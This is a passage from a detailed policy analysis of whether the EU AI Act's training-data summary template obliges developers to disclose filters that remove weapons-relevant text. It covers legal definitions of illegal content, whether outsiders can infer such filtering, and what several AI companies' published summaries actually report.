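The European Commission says it asks about illegal content because removing it lowers the risk that a model will reproduce it and spread it at scale. But a model could also reproduce and spread instructions for making a nerve agent, whether or not publishing them is a crime. The Commission's reason therefore supports asking about illegal content but doesn't explain why it left out dangerous content.

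Trade secrets are probably part of the explanation. Paragraph 18 of the notice describes a balance that keeps "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" confidential, and the final field expressly does not require providers to disclose details of their business practices. Open Future attributes the lack of detail to industry lobbying, though Warso does not cite a particular submission or discuss the switch from "unwanted" to "illegal". Secrecy explains the loss of detail better than it explains that switch, because a provider that can describe in general terms how a classifier removes terrorist content can do the same for one that removes weapons research.

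The connection with legal rights may explain the change of subject. Paragraph 18 requires providers to give more specific details only where people need them to exercise rights under EU law. A list of everything a provider considers unwanted could include spam, duplicate pages and bad grammar, most of which affects nobody's rights, while illegal content affects them more often. The new wording also addresses part of Open Future's objection, because providers no longer decide what the field covers. However, Open Future wanted that change to lead to more disclosure, and it led to less disclosure about hazard filters.

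The Commission's reason is not public, so all of this is inference from the documents. Some of the 111 stakeholders may have asked for the narrower wording. Neither the January slides nor the explanatory notice mentions weapons filters, so quite possibly nobody intended to leave them out of the field.

Blankvoort and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to work out an ideal answer for each field. They report that the final drafting took place "behind closed doors", and that they did not know precisely why the template has some fields and not others that seemed possible. Even Gahntz, one of the three, did not know, despite having taken part in the consultation from the outside and helped to write both the June 2024 proposal and the January 2025 comments.

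## Does weapons-relevant text count as illegal content?

Most weapons-relevant text does not count as illegal content. EU law treats instructions for making weapons as illegal when someone publishes them for a terrorist purpose, but hazard filters mainly remove scientific writing that anyone may lawfully publish. Field 3.2 of the public summary covers only illegal content, so a provider can usually complete it without mentioning the scientific papers it removed. It is less clear whether the provider can leave them out when the same filter also removes illegal text.

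### The wording of field 3.2

In its instructions for field 3.2, the European Commission calls measures against illegal content "advisable" if the training data is likely to include it, in particular child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and the unauthorised use of material protected by intellectual property rights.

The word "advisable" makes removal a recommendation. Providers must describe the measures they took, but the template does not require them to take any, so a provider that removed nothing could comply by saying so. Blankvoort and colleagues advise providers to state explicitly when a field does not apply to them, because an empty box is ambiguous.

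Other laws can be stricter about particular kinds of content. Under recital 12 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, a provider may not market an AI system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates child sexual abuse material unless the system has adequate safeguards. The recital lists data cleaning as one of these safeguards, so filtering can help determine whether a provider may sell the system at all. This prohibition does not cover weapons instructions.

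The words "in particular" show that the three examples in field 3.2 are not a complete list. Weapons-relevant text could fall within the field without matching any of them, as long as some EU law made it illegal.

### What EU law treats as illegal content

Neither the template nor the explanatory notice defines illegal content. The obvious source for a definition is the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which regulates online platforms and other services that carry their users' content. Article 3(h) defines illegal content as any information that is "not in compliance with Union law or the law of any Member State", whatever the subject of that law. The national law must itself comply with EU law.

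This definition formally applies only within the Digital Services Act. But the examples in recital 12 of that act include all three from field 3.2, and both texts use the phrase "non-authorised use". The template's drafters probably had the earlier law in mind.

The Digital Services Act expressly includes content that is illegal under national law, whereas field 3.2 refers only to content that is illegal "under Union law". That phrase must still include at least the national laws that implement EU rules, because EU criminal law works mostly through directives, which require member states to create offences in their own legal systems. Child sexual abuse material, the field's first example, is a crime under national laws of this kind.

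Laws that a country passed on its own initiative are a harder case. If a member state banned publishing any instructions for making a nerve agent, whatever the publisher's purpose, the instructions would be illegal content under the Digital Services Act, but a provider could argue that removing them fell outside field 3.2.

The Digital Services Act also covers information that is illegal "in relation to an activity". An advertisement for counterfeit goods, for example, is illegal because the sale is. But under Recital 12, an eyewitness video of a crime is not illegal content merely because it shows an illegal act, if recording and sharing the video are lawful. By the same reasoning, a paper on how a pathogen spreads does not become illegal merely because a criminal could use its findings to build a biological weapon.

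The AI Act gives some support for treating dangerous content and illegal content as different things. Its list of large-scale risks, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, includes "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content" and, as a separate item, the risk that models will make it easier to develop CBRN weapons. This is weak evidence, because items on the list overlap. Disinformation, for example, is a kind of false content but has its own entry.

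### When weapons instructions become terrorist content

Of the three examples in field 3.2, only terrorist content is likely to include weapons instructions because of what they teach. *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) defines the term and requires companies that store and publish material for their users to remove terrorist content within one hour of receiving an order from a national authority. Its definition is the clearest guide to what the template means, although the regulation does not cover AI training.

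Article 2(7)(d) of the regulation covers material that gives instruction on making or using explosives, firearms, other weapons, or "noxious or hazardous substances" for the purpose of committing a terrorist offence. Recital 11 explicitly includes CBRN substances. A manual that an extremist group publishes to help its followers produce a toxin clearly qualifies.

The terrorist purpose is essential, although the punctuation of Article 2(7)(d) leaves some doubt. It ends with "or on other specific methods or techniques for the purpose of committing" a terrorist offence, with no comma before "for". A reader could conclude that the purpose matters only for the "other" methods, and that any instructions for making a weapon are terrorist content, including a manufacturer's guide to a hunting rifle. Recital 11 has the comma, and under it the definition should be consistent with the offences in the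 EU's terrorism directive, where the purpose applies to every kind of instruction.

Article 1(3) exempts material published for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, or to prevent or counter terrorism. The exemption depends on the true purpose of publication, so an extremist group can't qualify just by labelling its material as research. Authorities should also consider the wording, the context and the potential for harm. Another important factor is whether the material comes from a group on the EU's terrorist list.

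The European Union's terrorism directive, *Directive (EU) 2017/541* (2017), regulates people's conduct rather than classifying documents. Article 7 requires member states to criminalise providing instruction on weapons or hazardous substances for a terrorist purpose, if the instructor acts intentionally and knows that someone intends to use the skills for that purpose. Article 3 lists researching or developing CBRN weapons as a possible terrorist offence, but only if the person aims to intimidate a population, coerce a government or international organisation, or destabilise a country or such an organisation.

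A virologist who publishes a paper for other virologists meets neither the purpose condition nor the knowledge condition. Recital 40 confirms this by stating that the directive is not intended to restrict the dissemination of information for scientific or academic purposes.

Receiving such instruction for a terrorist purpose is also an offence under Article 8. A developer whose crawler downloads an extremist manual along with millions of other pages would not normally commit this offence by copying the manual to train a model. Recital 11 of the directive requires an intention to commit or contribute to a terrorist offence, and it distinguishes this from collecting material for legitimate purposes such as research.

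Whether a text is illegal under these laws depends heavily on who published it and why, but a hazard filter usually scores only the words. The same instructions could be terrorist content on an extremist group's channel and lawful in an academic study of the group, yet a filter might give both copies the same score.

### Five documents

The table applies these rules to five kinds of document. It assumes that the provider had the right to use each one.

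| Document | Might a hazard filter remove it? | Does field 3.2 cover the removal? |
|---|---|---|
| Extremist manual with weapons instructions | Yes | Yes, as terrorist content |
| Peer-reviewed virology paper | Yes, if it is about a dangerous pathogen | No |
| Chemical patent | Yes, if the filter covers toxic chemicals | No |
| Declassified history of a weapons programme | Possibly, because of its vocabulary | No |
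| Biology textbook | Possibly, if the filter uses only keywords | No |

The legal test has little to do with danger. The virology paper is exempt because it was published for research, but it could be more useful to a skilled attacker than the extremist manual, which might be inaccurate or incomplete.

The patent is lawful for a slightly different reason. It has no terrorist purpose, so the definition of terrorist content doesn't cover it and it doesn't need the exemption for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes. That exemption might not apply anyway, because a company publishes a patent to obtain exclusive rights over an invention.

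A declassified history may name many agents and production methods without explaining how to reproduce them. A keyword filter could remove it anyway, while a classifier might keep it. The same is true of a textbook with chapters on bacteria and toxins. Both texts are lawful to publish, so the illegal-content field does not cover their removal.

The table's answer for the virology paper or the textbook could change if the provider's copy came from a pirate library, because field 3.2 lists the unauthorised use of copyrighted material as its third example of illegal content. A provider that blocked the pirate site would have to describe that measure in general terms, but as a copyright measure, and would not need to mention that some of the papers were dangerous.

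### How much of the removed text is lawful

Hazard filters target documents like the virology paper far more than documents like the manual. The researchers who tested these filters aimed them at text on biology and medicine, not at terrorist publications.

O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter removed about one document in twelve, and terrorist manuals could hardly account for more than a tiny fraction of those. In the final phase of training, the team's classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the keywords had flagged, so many of them were not hazardous by the team's own standard.

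The share of lawful text in what a commercial hazard filter removes is probably high, though the exact figure is unknown. Developers use these filters to limit what their models can help people do, and a technical paper can add to those capabilities even if it was published legally.

### The exclusion for data selection

Field 3.2 excludes "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model". There are two ways to interpret this.

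On the broad interpretation, data selection means any choice about which documents to train on, whether the aim is to increase capability or to reduce a dangerous capability. A hazard filter is then a selection practice, and the provider can leave it out of the summary. The words "for example" support this interpretation, since they normally introduce one case among several. So does the Commission's aim of keeping curation methods confidential, since curation can involve removing virology papers as well as adding high-quality ones.

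On the narrow interpretation, the example shows that the drafters wanted to protect the choices companies make to improve their models, such as favouring well-written web pages or adding more computer code. The exclusion would then not apply to a hazard filter, which is meant to make the model worse at something. One argument for this view is that the exclusion must have some limit, because blacklists, keywords and classifiers are all ways of selecting data, yet they are also the field's examples of measures that providers should describe.

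The text better supports the broad interpretation, because "for example" is hard to read as "only". However, the exclusion can't cover the removal of illegal content. Every such removal is also a choice about training data, so if the exclusion covered all such choices, providers would have nothing to describe. The most coherent reading is that the exclusion covers choices between lawful documents, whether those choices raise or lower the model's capability.

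The two interpretations lead to the same result for a filter that removes only lawful papers. Even if the exclusion does not apply, the filter is outside the field because it removes no illegal content. The disagreement matters when a filter also removes some illegal content. A provider might then try to classify the whole filter as data selection and leave it out, which the qualified version of the broad interpretation would not allow.

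No court appears to have ruled on the exclusion. The European Commission calls the template "the sole guidance" for writing public summaries, and its answers to common questions do not cover data selection. Blankvoort and colleagues found no earlier work on these summaries in the literature review for their March 2026 study. They recommend that the AI Office publish a guide to the information it expects in each field.

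### One classifier that removes both

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to find text that could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer uses it to remove 200 extremist manuals and 40,000 lawful scientific papers from its training data, and has no other filter for terrorist content.

The developer could argue that it has nothing to describe in field 3.2. The field covers measures "taken to avoid or remove illegal content", which suggests that the measure's aim matters. This developer aimed to prevent the misuse of biology, and the manuals happened to be among the documents it removed.

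This argument is weak if the developer knew what its classifier would remove. Anyone building a filter for weapons instructions can expect it to remove some that terrorists wrote. The Commission included the field because removing illegal content lowers the risk that a model will reproduce it, and the classifier lowers that risk whatever the developer's main aim was. The better view is that the developer should describe the classifier, especially since the developer uses nothing else to remove terrorist manuals.

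The answer could change if the developer organised its filtering differently. Suppose it first ran a filter for terrorist content, which removed all 200 manuals, and then ran the biological weapons classifier, which removed only the papers. The developer would have to describe the first filter but not the second. Two developers with identical training data could therefore have different duties to disclose how they produced it.

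The developer with a single classifier could probably comply with one sentence, such as "We use a machine-learning classifier to remove terrorist content, including instructions for making weapons." The phrase about weapons may be optional, because the field requires only a general description and "terrorist content" is the template's own term. The developer would not have to mention that the classifier also removed lawful papers, how many it removed or which scientific subjects they covered.

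A critic could object that this answer is not the accurate and comprehensive reporting that the explanatory notice calls for, because it would mislead readers into assuming that the classifier removed terrorist content and little else, when more than 99 percent of the removed documents were lawful. The developer could reply that the answer is comprehensive on what the field covers, which does not include its choices between lawful documents. The developer has the stronger case on the current wording.

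The developer must still be accurate, so it could not claim that its classifier removes only illegal content or that its filtering did not affect lawful scientific papers.

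## Can a reader infer the filter from the rest of the summary?

A reader usually cannot infer the filter from the rest of the summary. A developer that omits its hazard filter from the data-processing fields must still report roughly how much text it used and where the text came from. A filter can change those answers, but the changes are small and most have other plausible explanations. Tests of the finished model can add some evidence, mainly when the developer has released the weights.

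Brackwater, a large AI company invented for this example, collected 20 trillion tokens of text, half from public datasets and half with its own crawler. Its filter removes 0.5 percent of each half, mainly papers on dangerous pathogens. The company also keeps its crawler away from some sites that publish many such papers. In its summary, it answers every compulsory question truthfully and leaves the optional boxes empty.

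### Size and type of data

The filter removes 100 billion tokens and leaves 19.9 trillion, so Brackwater ticks the box for "more than 10 trillion" with or without the filter. A 0.5 percent filter changes the box only if the developer started with between 10 and 10.05 trillion tokens, and even then the reader would see only a tick in the middle box.

Maynard found in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that the top box covers models as different as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters.

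Even an exact count of training tokens might not show that data was filtered. O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of their filtered data so that their filtered and unfiltered models all trained on 550 billion tokens.

The synthetic-data field is no more helpful. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers with false information and added the results to the training data to see if this would suppress dangerous knowledge further. It didn't clearly help. A company that sold a model trained this way would have to name Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its summary and tick "text", but would not have to mention biology.

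### The dataset list

One of Brackwater's public datasets is a collection of scientific papers with 310 billion tokens, or 3.1 percent of the 10 trillion tokens of public text before filtering. This is just above the 3 percent threshold for naming a dataset. The collection contains far more pathogen research than ordinary web pages do, so the filter removes 8 percent of it and leaves about 285 billion tokens. Its share falls to about 2.9 percent, and Brackwater no longer has to name it, even though it is one of the sources the filter affected most.

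A filter can also add a dataset to the list. Brackwater's public text now totals 9.95 trillion tokens, so the threshold has fallen from 300 billion to 298.5 billion. A collection of computer code with 299 billion tokens, none of which the filter removed, is now large enough to name. A reader would see the code collection but no science collection, and probably conclude that Brackwater was more interested in programming than in science.

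Both effects occur only when a dataset is very close to the threshold. With these figures, the science collection drops off the list only if it had between 300 and about 324 billion tokens before filtering. A larger collection stays on the list under its usual name. Its entry will look the same as if the developer had used every document, unless the developer considers filtering to be partial use of the dataset.

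Filtering individual tokens leaves even less for a reader to notice. Rathi and Radford tested one version that keeps the sensitive tokens in the text but does not train the model to predict them, and another that replaces each one with a placeholder. Both versions keep every document in its dataset, so a developer could use either without changing the size band, dataset list or domain list in its summary.

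### The list of websites

Brackwater must also list the top 10 percent of the domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content. Real summaries do not always include this list, but suppose Brackwater publishes a complete one.

The European Commission's template requires only the domain name of each listed site, such as "example.com". Removing individual papers from a large site has little effect on this list, because the site still supplies plenty of other text. If Brackwater skipped a university's virology pages but scraped the rest of its site, the university would still be on the list.

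A site that Brackwater blocked completely will be missing from the list. Suppose a reader notices that a well-known archive of virology papers is not there. Brackwater may have blocked it, but it's also possible that the archive's owner opted out, the crawler never visited, or the archive ranked below the top 10 percent. The model may even have trained on the archive's papers through a public dataset such as Common Crawl, which developers list separately.

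Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives an idea of how much the reader has learned. Suppose the reader initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Brackwater blocks sites of this kind. If it does, the archive is 90 percent likely to be missing, because the block list may have overlooked it. If it doesn't, the archive is still 60 percent likely to be missing for one of the other reasons. The probability that Brackwater blocks such sites, given that this one is missing, is then:

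(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

Among 100 developers like Brackwater, 30 would block such sites, and 27 of their lists would lack the archive. The other 70 would not block them, and 42 of their lists would also lack it. So 27 of the 69 lists without the archive would come from developers that block such sites. The archive's absence raises the reader's estimate that Brackwater blocks them from 30 to 39 percent, which is still less likely than not.

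Finding the archive on the list would be stronger evidence. On the same assumptions, it would reduce the probability of blocking from 30 to about 10 percent. But a reader still couldn't tell whether Brackwater had scraped the archive and then deleted its most sensitive papers.

The result depends heavily on how likely the site was to be missing anyway. The figures below are also invented, and all assume a 30 percent prior chance of blocking.

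| Missing site | Chance it is missing if the developer blocks such sites | Chance it is missing if the developer does not | Updated probability of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small laboratory's website | 99% | 95% | 31% |
| The virology archive | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| One of the largest scientific sites on the web | 90% | 10% | 79% |

A reader could check more sites. Five missing archives would raise the probability of blocking to about 76 percent if each absence were independent evidence, but the absences are unlikely to be independent. Five journals from one publisher probably share a policy on crawlers, so a single opt-out could explain all five absences.

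### When the inference works

Readers can learn more if a developer names a public dataset whose creators documented what they removed. The template requires a link to each large public dataset where one is available. If someone filtered a dataset with O'Brien and colleagues' published code and then released the filtered version, a reader of a later developer's summary could follow the link and find out how the filter worked. The removed papers could still have entered the model's training data from another source.

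Comparing the summaries for two versions of a model can also help. Suppose the virology archive was on the list for Brackwater's previous model but is missing from the list for the new one. The crawler had already found the archive, and the archive was large enough to list. If there is only a 15 percent chance that it would drop off the list without blocking, the probability that Brackwater blocks such sites rises from 30 to 72 percent. The reader should still check whether the archive has changed its robots.txt file to exclude the crawler. The form has a space for links to previous versions of a summary, but a new model may have a separate summary, so the reader might have to find the older one without a link.

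A note that Brackwater used only part of an archive could also mention a safety filter. Dataset sizes, which the template suggests as a voluntary addition, offer another clue. If the archive's creators report 310 billion tokens and Brackwater reports using 285 billion, a reader can calculate that about 8 percent is missing. However, removing duplicates or counting tokens differently could produce the same gap.

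An empty box is much weaker evidence because of the ambiguity Blankvoort and colleagues warn about. Brackwater's empty optional boxes are compatible with an elaborate filter, a crude one or no filter.

Readers also have to trust the providers' answers. Maynard points out that the summaries are self-reported and that no outside body checks, for example, whether a provider that denies using crawled data is telling the truth.

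### Can outsiders detect what a model trained on?

A researcher who learns little from the summary could test the model itself using membership inference, which means trying to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Many methods rely on models tending to predict text they have trained on slightly better than text they haven't. The strongest methods compare the model with "reference models" that the researcher trains with and without the text.

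For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models to find out how well membership inference can work. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the method gives a higher score to a text from the training data than to one from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The method achieved AUCs between 0.547 and 0.699 on models of various sizes that were trained on their data once, which is common practice. It did better when a model was trained on the same text repeatedly. For one small model, two passes over half the data raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

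This is not accurate enough to establish that a developer excluded a particular paper. It would also be difficult to repeat on a commercial model, because the researcher would have to train many similar models for reference and know roughly how the developer trained the original. Methods without reference models need less computation, but Hayes and colleagues report that they often perform no better than guessing. The largest model in the study had about 1 billion parameters, so the results are only indirect evidence about the most advanced systems.

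Some earlier studies reported scores of around 0.8, but Hayes and colleagues explain that these are unreliable. The studies compared texts from before and after a model's training cut-off, which differ in ways unrelated to whether the model saw them. A test for hazard filtering could easily go wrong in the same way. The papers a weapons filter removes differ in subject from those it keeps, so the test might detect the subject rather than the filter.

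Researchers can combine weak signals from many texts to judge whether a model trained on a whole dataset. According to *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025), the statistical test for this needs examples already known to be inside or outside the training data. The public summary could supply some, since documents in the large public datasets it names are likely members and anything written after the cut-off date it reports is a non-member. But if the developer filtered a dataset, the reader doesn't know which documents were kept, and using newer texts as non-members brings back the problem with dates.

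Asking the model to recite a text is also an unreliable way to tell whether the developer removed it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40 percent of them. Some passages survived as near-duplicates or in fragments, and others followed such an obvious pattern that the model could work out the rest. When the team also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1 percent. A model may therefore recite part of a virology paper even though its developer removed the paper, because a web page quoting it stayed in the training data.

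The most reliable method is to search the training data. In *Critical Confabulation* (2025), researchers needed to be sure that a model had never seen an unpublished collection of texts. They knew of no reliable detection method that works on every model, so they chose OLMo-2, whose training data is public, and searched all of it for every sentence in their collection. Outsiders can't do this when a developer keeps its training data private, as most commercial developers do.

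### Can missing knowledge reveal a filter?

A researcher could instead test the model on biology questions. If it does well on ordinary ones but no better than chance on those close to weapons work, a hazard filter is one possible reason. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models fit this pattern.

Test scores can mislead a reader about filtering in both directions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the full WMDP-Bio test, where guessing scores 25 percent, so a model can appear to know more than it does. A model may also learn a subject from fragments that a filter missed. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned basic French from short phrases in English documents. A low score may only mean that the model is small or that its sources contained little virology before any filtering.

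Developers can also suppress knowledge after pretraining, by training the model to refuse or by unlearning, which is further training meant to remove the knowledge itself. They can combine these methods with filtering, and Rathi and Radford found that models trained on token-filtered data learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. A user who sees only refusals can't tell whether the model has the knowledge requested.

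O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of later training that disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics internally. The two approaches performed about equally well when the team only asked the models questions. But when the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, those with circuit breaking quickly regained their knowledge of biological threats, while the filtered models' knowledge did not improve.

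One practical test for an open-weight model is to fine-tune it briefly on unrelated data. If the knowledge comes back, the model learned it in pretraining and the developer suppressed it later. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* found that minimal fine-tuning easily restores what many models seem to have forgotten. If the knowledge doesn't return, filtering is more likely, although the model might not have seen much of the relevant text even without filtering. The test takes little compute for small models. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks on a 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Users of a closed model generally can't run the test because they don't have the weights.

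Researchers can also look for signs of unlearning. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect whether a model had undergone unlearning. It was more than 90 percent accurate even on questions unrelated to the removed knowledge, and larger models were easier to identify. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) tested 258 models and identified, with up to 99 percent accuracy, the examples that developers had tried to remove. They warn that this could expose "the internal policies of model creators", such as which topics a company considers too dangerous.

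These methods work because unlearning changes a model that has already been trained. Filtering doesn't, so it may leave no comparable trace. A researcher could still argue by elimination that filtering is more likely if a model lacks knowledge of dangerous viruses and shows no sign of unlearning. But the classifier was trained on examples of original and unlearned models, and it might miss an unlearning method that those examples didn't include.

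*SVELA at EVALITA 2026* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that came closer to testing the relevant distinction. Teams received models that had undergone unlearning and had to classify facts about fictional people as retained, forgotten or never seen. A fact removed by a perfect hazard filter would count as never seen. The organisers concluded that the problem is intrinsically difficult, especially for individual facts.

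One team's results give a sense of the difficulty. In *Eraserhead at SVELA*, Berta and Cerquitelli used a model's numerical scores for each possible next token, which many commercial services do not provide. When they combined several questions about each person, they achieved an average F1 score of 0.33 on a model with 3 billion parameters, compared with 0.29 for the organisers' baseline. They scored 0.28 on individual facts. Random guessing among three equally common categories would score about 0.33, although the categories in this task may not have been equally common. Other teams may have done better.

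OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models show how much easier it is to learn about a filter when the developer discloses it. In a forum post, *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, an outside researcher studied rare entries in the vocabulary that gpt-oss shares with GPT-5. The researcher tested whether the models could translate these entries and found evidence that GPT-5 had trained on phrases from adult websites. This method works for rare strings because a model has few other ways to learn what they mean, whereas it could piece together facts about a virus from many different texts. A commenter objected that one of the post's measurements has several possible causes. Readers don't have to infer the weapons filter, because OpenAI states in the *gpt-oss* model card that it reused the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o.

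## What have developers written so far?

In the public summaries that the AI Act requires, developers have written less about what they remove from their training data than OpenAI chose to disclose in the gpt-oss model card. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Swiss team behind the Apertus models all report some filtering in their summaries, but none mentions weapons, CBRN or dangerous knowledge as a reason for it.

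### OpenAI

OpenAI comes closest to disclosing a hazard filter. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the text data as "curated and filtered for quality and safety" and makes similar statements about images, audio, video, smaller public datasets and crawled pages. It never explains which content OpenAI considers unsafe, so "safety" could refer to filtering out pornography, racist abuse or instructions for making a nerve agent.

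The summary doesn't make clear whether OpenAI filtered CBRN text from GPT-6 Astra's training data. OpenAI already had a filter for such text, described in the gpt-oss card, and may well have kept using it. But filtering matters more for an open-weight model like gpt-oss, because OpenAI can't monitor what people do with weights they have downloaded. OpenAI can block dangerous requests to GPT-6 Astra, and may have decided that this was enough.

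OpenAI gives more detail about data removal that affects legal rights. It names the US Trade Representative's list of pirate sites, which it consults when excluding websites, and reports that it filters out personal information. Some of this is in an optional comment box, so the company sometimes writes more than the template requires. But it entered "N/A" in field 3.3, the optional field where a hazard filter would fit best.

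In field 3.2, which covers illegal content, OpenAI writes that its measures "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal material. A hazard filter could use most of the same tools. But OpenAI doesn't name any type of illegal content, and "may" leaves open whether it used a particular tool for this model.

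The only large public dataset that OpenAI names is Common Crawl. OpenAI writes that the training data "includes text from Common Crawl", which suggests that it used only part of the archive. If so, the template's instruction to explain the selection would apply. The closest OpenAI comes to an explanation is a comment on opt-outs and pirate sites. It mentions safety filtering in the field for smaller public datasets, but not in the entry for Common Crawl.

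OpenAI also lists categories of website instead of the domain names the template requires. These categories include academic, research and patent repositories, which publish much of the text that a hazard filter would target. Without the names, readers cannot check whether a particular virology archive is missing. The AI Accountability Lab, the Trinity College Dublin research group where Blankvoort works, found in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled.

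Comparing OpenAI's summaries for three successive models also doesn't reveal whether the company strengthened, weakened or dropped a CBRN filter in the nine months between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) contain the same six references to safety filtering and the same answers in fields 3.2 and 3.3. OpenAI did update other answers. For example, it reported a larger size band for video from GPT-5.5 onwards and listed different models as generators of its synthetic data each time.

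### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 doesn't mention safety filtering. This omission is more surprising because the company published the CBRN filtering experiment by Chen and colleagues. In field 3.2, the company wrote a single sentence listing "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" as ways it removes illegal content. In field 3.3, it wrote "Not applicable".

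That is an odd answer to an open question about data processing. Anthropic writes on its Transparency Hub, a website about its models, that it used several cleaning and filtering methods for Claude Sonnet 5.5, "including deduplication and classification". Removing duplicates is unrelated to illegal content, so if Anthropic also did it for Opus 5, it could have entered that in field 3.3. "Classification" might refer to a hazard filter, but developers also use classifiers to sort text by quality or language.

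According to the same website, Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 with the protections against chemical and biological misuse that it had used for Opus 5. Anthropic therefore tells the public that it guards against this danger after training, but it does not mention the subject when it describes its training data.

One explanation is that Anthropic doesn't use a hazard filter for these models. Chen and colleagues found only a modest effect from filtering, and the company may have decided to rely on other protections. Another explanation is that it uses a filter and keeps it confidential, since it could have written the same summary in either case.

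### Apertus

The developers of Apertus, a family of open models, disclose much more about their data. In the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Apertus 1.5, they report that the data totals about 17 trillion tokens, name and link to their large datasets, and point readers to the code they used to prepare the data.

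In field 3.2, the institute describes a classifier that removes "toxic" documents, and it links to the classifier's training data. It adds that other classifiers, which score text quality, also help remove problematic content. Much toxic text is rude or hateful but lawful, so this answer goes beyond illegal content. Another developer could report a hazard filter in the same field, though it doesn't have to.

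Apertus 1.5 probably has no weapons filter. The toxicity classifier is not a hazard filter, because such classifiers detect things like abusive language and would normally let a virology paper through. The institute also writes that it particularly emphasized legal, medical and scientific content for this release.

Neither this summary nor Anthropic's mentions a weapons filter. The omission is better evidence here that none was used, because anyone can read the data-preparation code and look for a step that removes text about weapons. A full check was not yet possible when the institute wrote the summary, because the text-preparation code for version 1.5 had not been released. However, the institute describes the processing as very similar to that of version 1, whose code was already public.

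In field 3.3, the institute describes a technique called Goldfish loss, which it uses to keep the model from reproducing copyrighted text. The institute skips prediction training on an average of one token in every 50 so that the model can't learn long passages word for word. One of Rathi and Radford's filters similarly skips prediction training on sensitive tokens. A developer that used that method against weapons knowledge could describe it in this field in a few sentences, as the institute did for copyright.

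Even this summary has gaps. The institute ticked "yes" for using crawlers and for using synthetic data, but gave no further details about either.

| Developer and models | Field 3.2: illegal content | Field 3.3: other information | Safety filtering elsewhere in the summary | Weapons or CBRN mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra | Measures that "may include" keywords, hash-matching and classifiers | "N/A" | Six references, with no topics named | No |
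| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5 | Filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking | "Not applicable" | None | No |
| Swiss National AI Institute: Apertus 1.5 | Toxicity and quality classifiers | Goldfish loss | Removal of toxic content | No |

### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

In its voluntary *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, Google says it applies "safety filtering" and removes harmful content, including material that is pornographic, violent or in breach of laws on child sexual abuse material. The passage doesn't mention weapons, but "including" means the list may be incomplete, so Google could have a hazard filter without contradicting the card.

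Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* doesn't describe data processing itself but refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card. This is reasonable if nothing changed, since the newer model is based on Gemini 3 Pro. But if Google added a filter between the two models, readers would find only the earlier list of filters.

Meta is vaguer, writing on a general page about its training data that its processing "may include" removing duplicates and low-quality content and "applying privacy and safety safeguards". It says this is to protect privacy and help ensure the quality and safety of the data. This description could equally refer to a hazard filter or to the removal of spam and phone numbers.

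xAI appears to have disclosed less than the template requires about illegal content. The AI Accountability Lab reports that the company's summary for Grok does not describe the removal of child sexual abuse material, or any other relevant measure, in field 3.2. Readers therefore can't use that field to learn even about the most common kind of filtering.

In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard notes that xAI had not signed the Code of Practice when it published its summary, but that answer concerns copyright commitments. Blankvoort and colleagues point out that xAI did sign the code's security chapter. BCLP's summary of the code lists filtering training data as an example of a safety measure, so xAI may have to discuss a hazard filter with the AI Office even if it says nothing about it publicly.

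The AI Accountability Lab criticises Microsoft for writing in its summaries that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, because readers can't tell whether it used them for a specific model. An earlier Microsoft document for the Phi-4 model was even less informative. Blankvoort and colleagues found that Microsoft answered a question about public data there with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

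Blankvoort and colleagues report that SpeakLeash, the open project that develops the Polish model Bielik, used an optional comment box to describe the purpose of its data, including its focus on Polish and EU law and its use of Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. So some providers do write about subjects that matter to them when the template doesn't require it, mostly copyright or language.

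### Other transparency schemes

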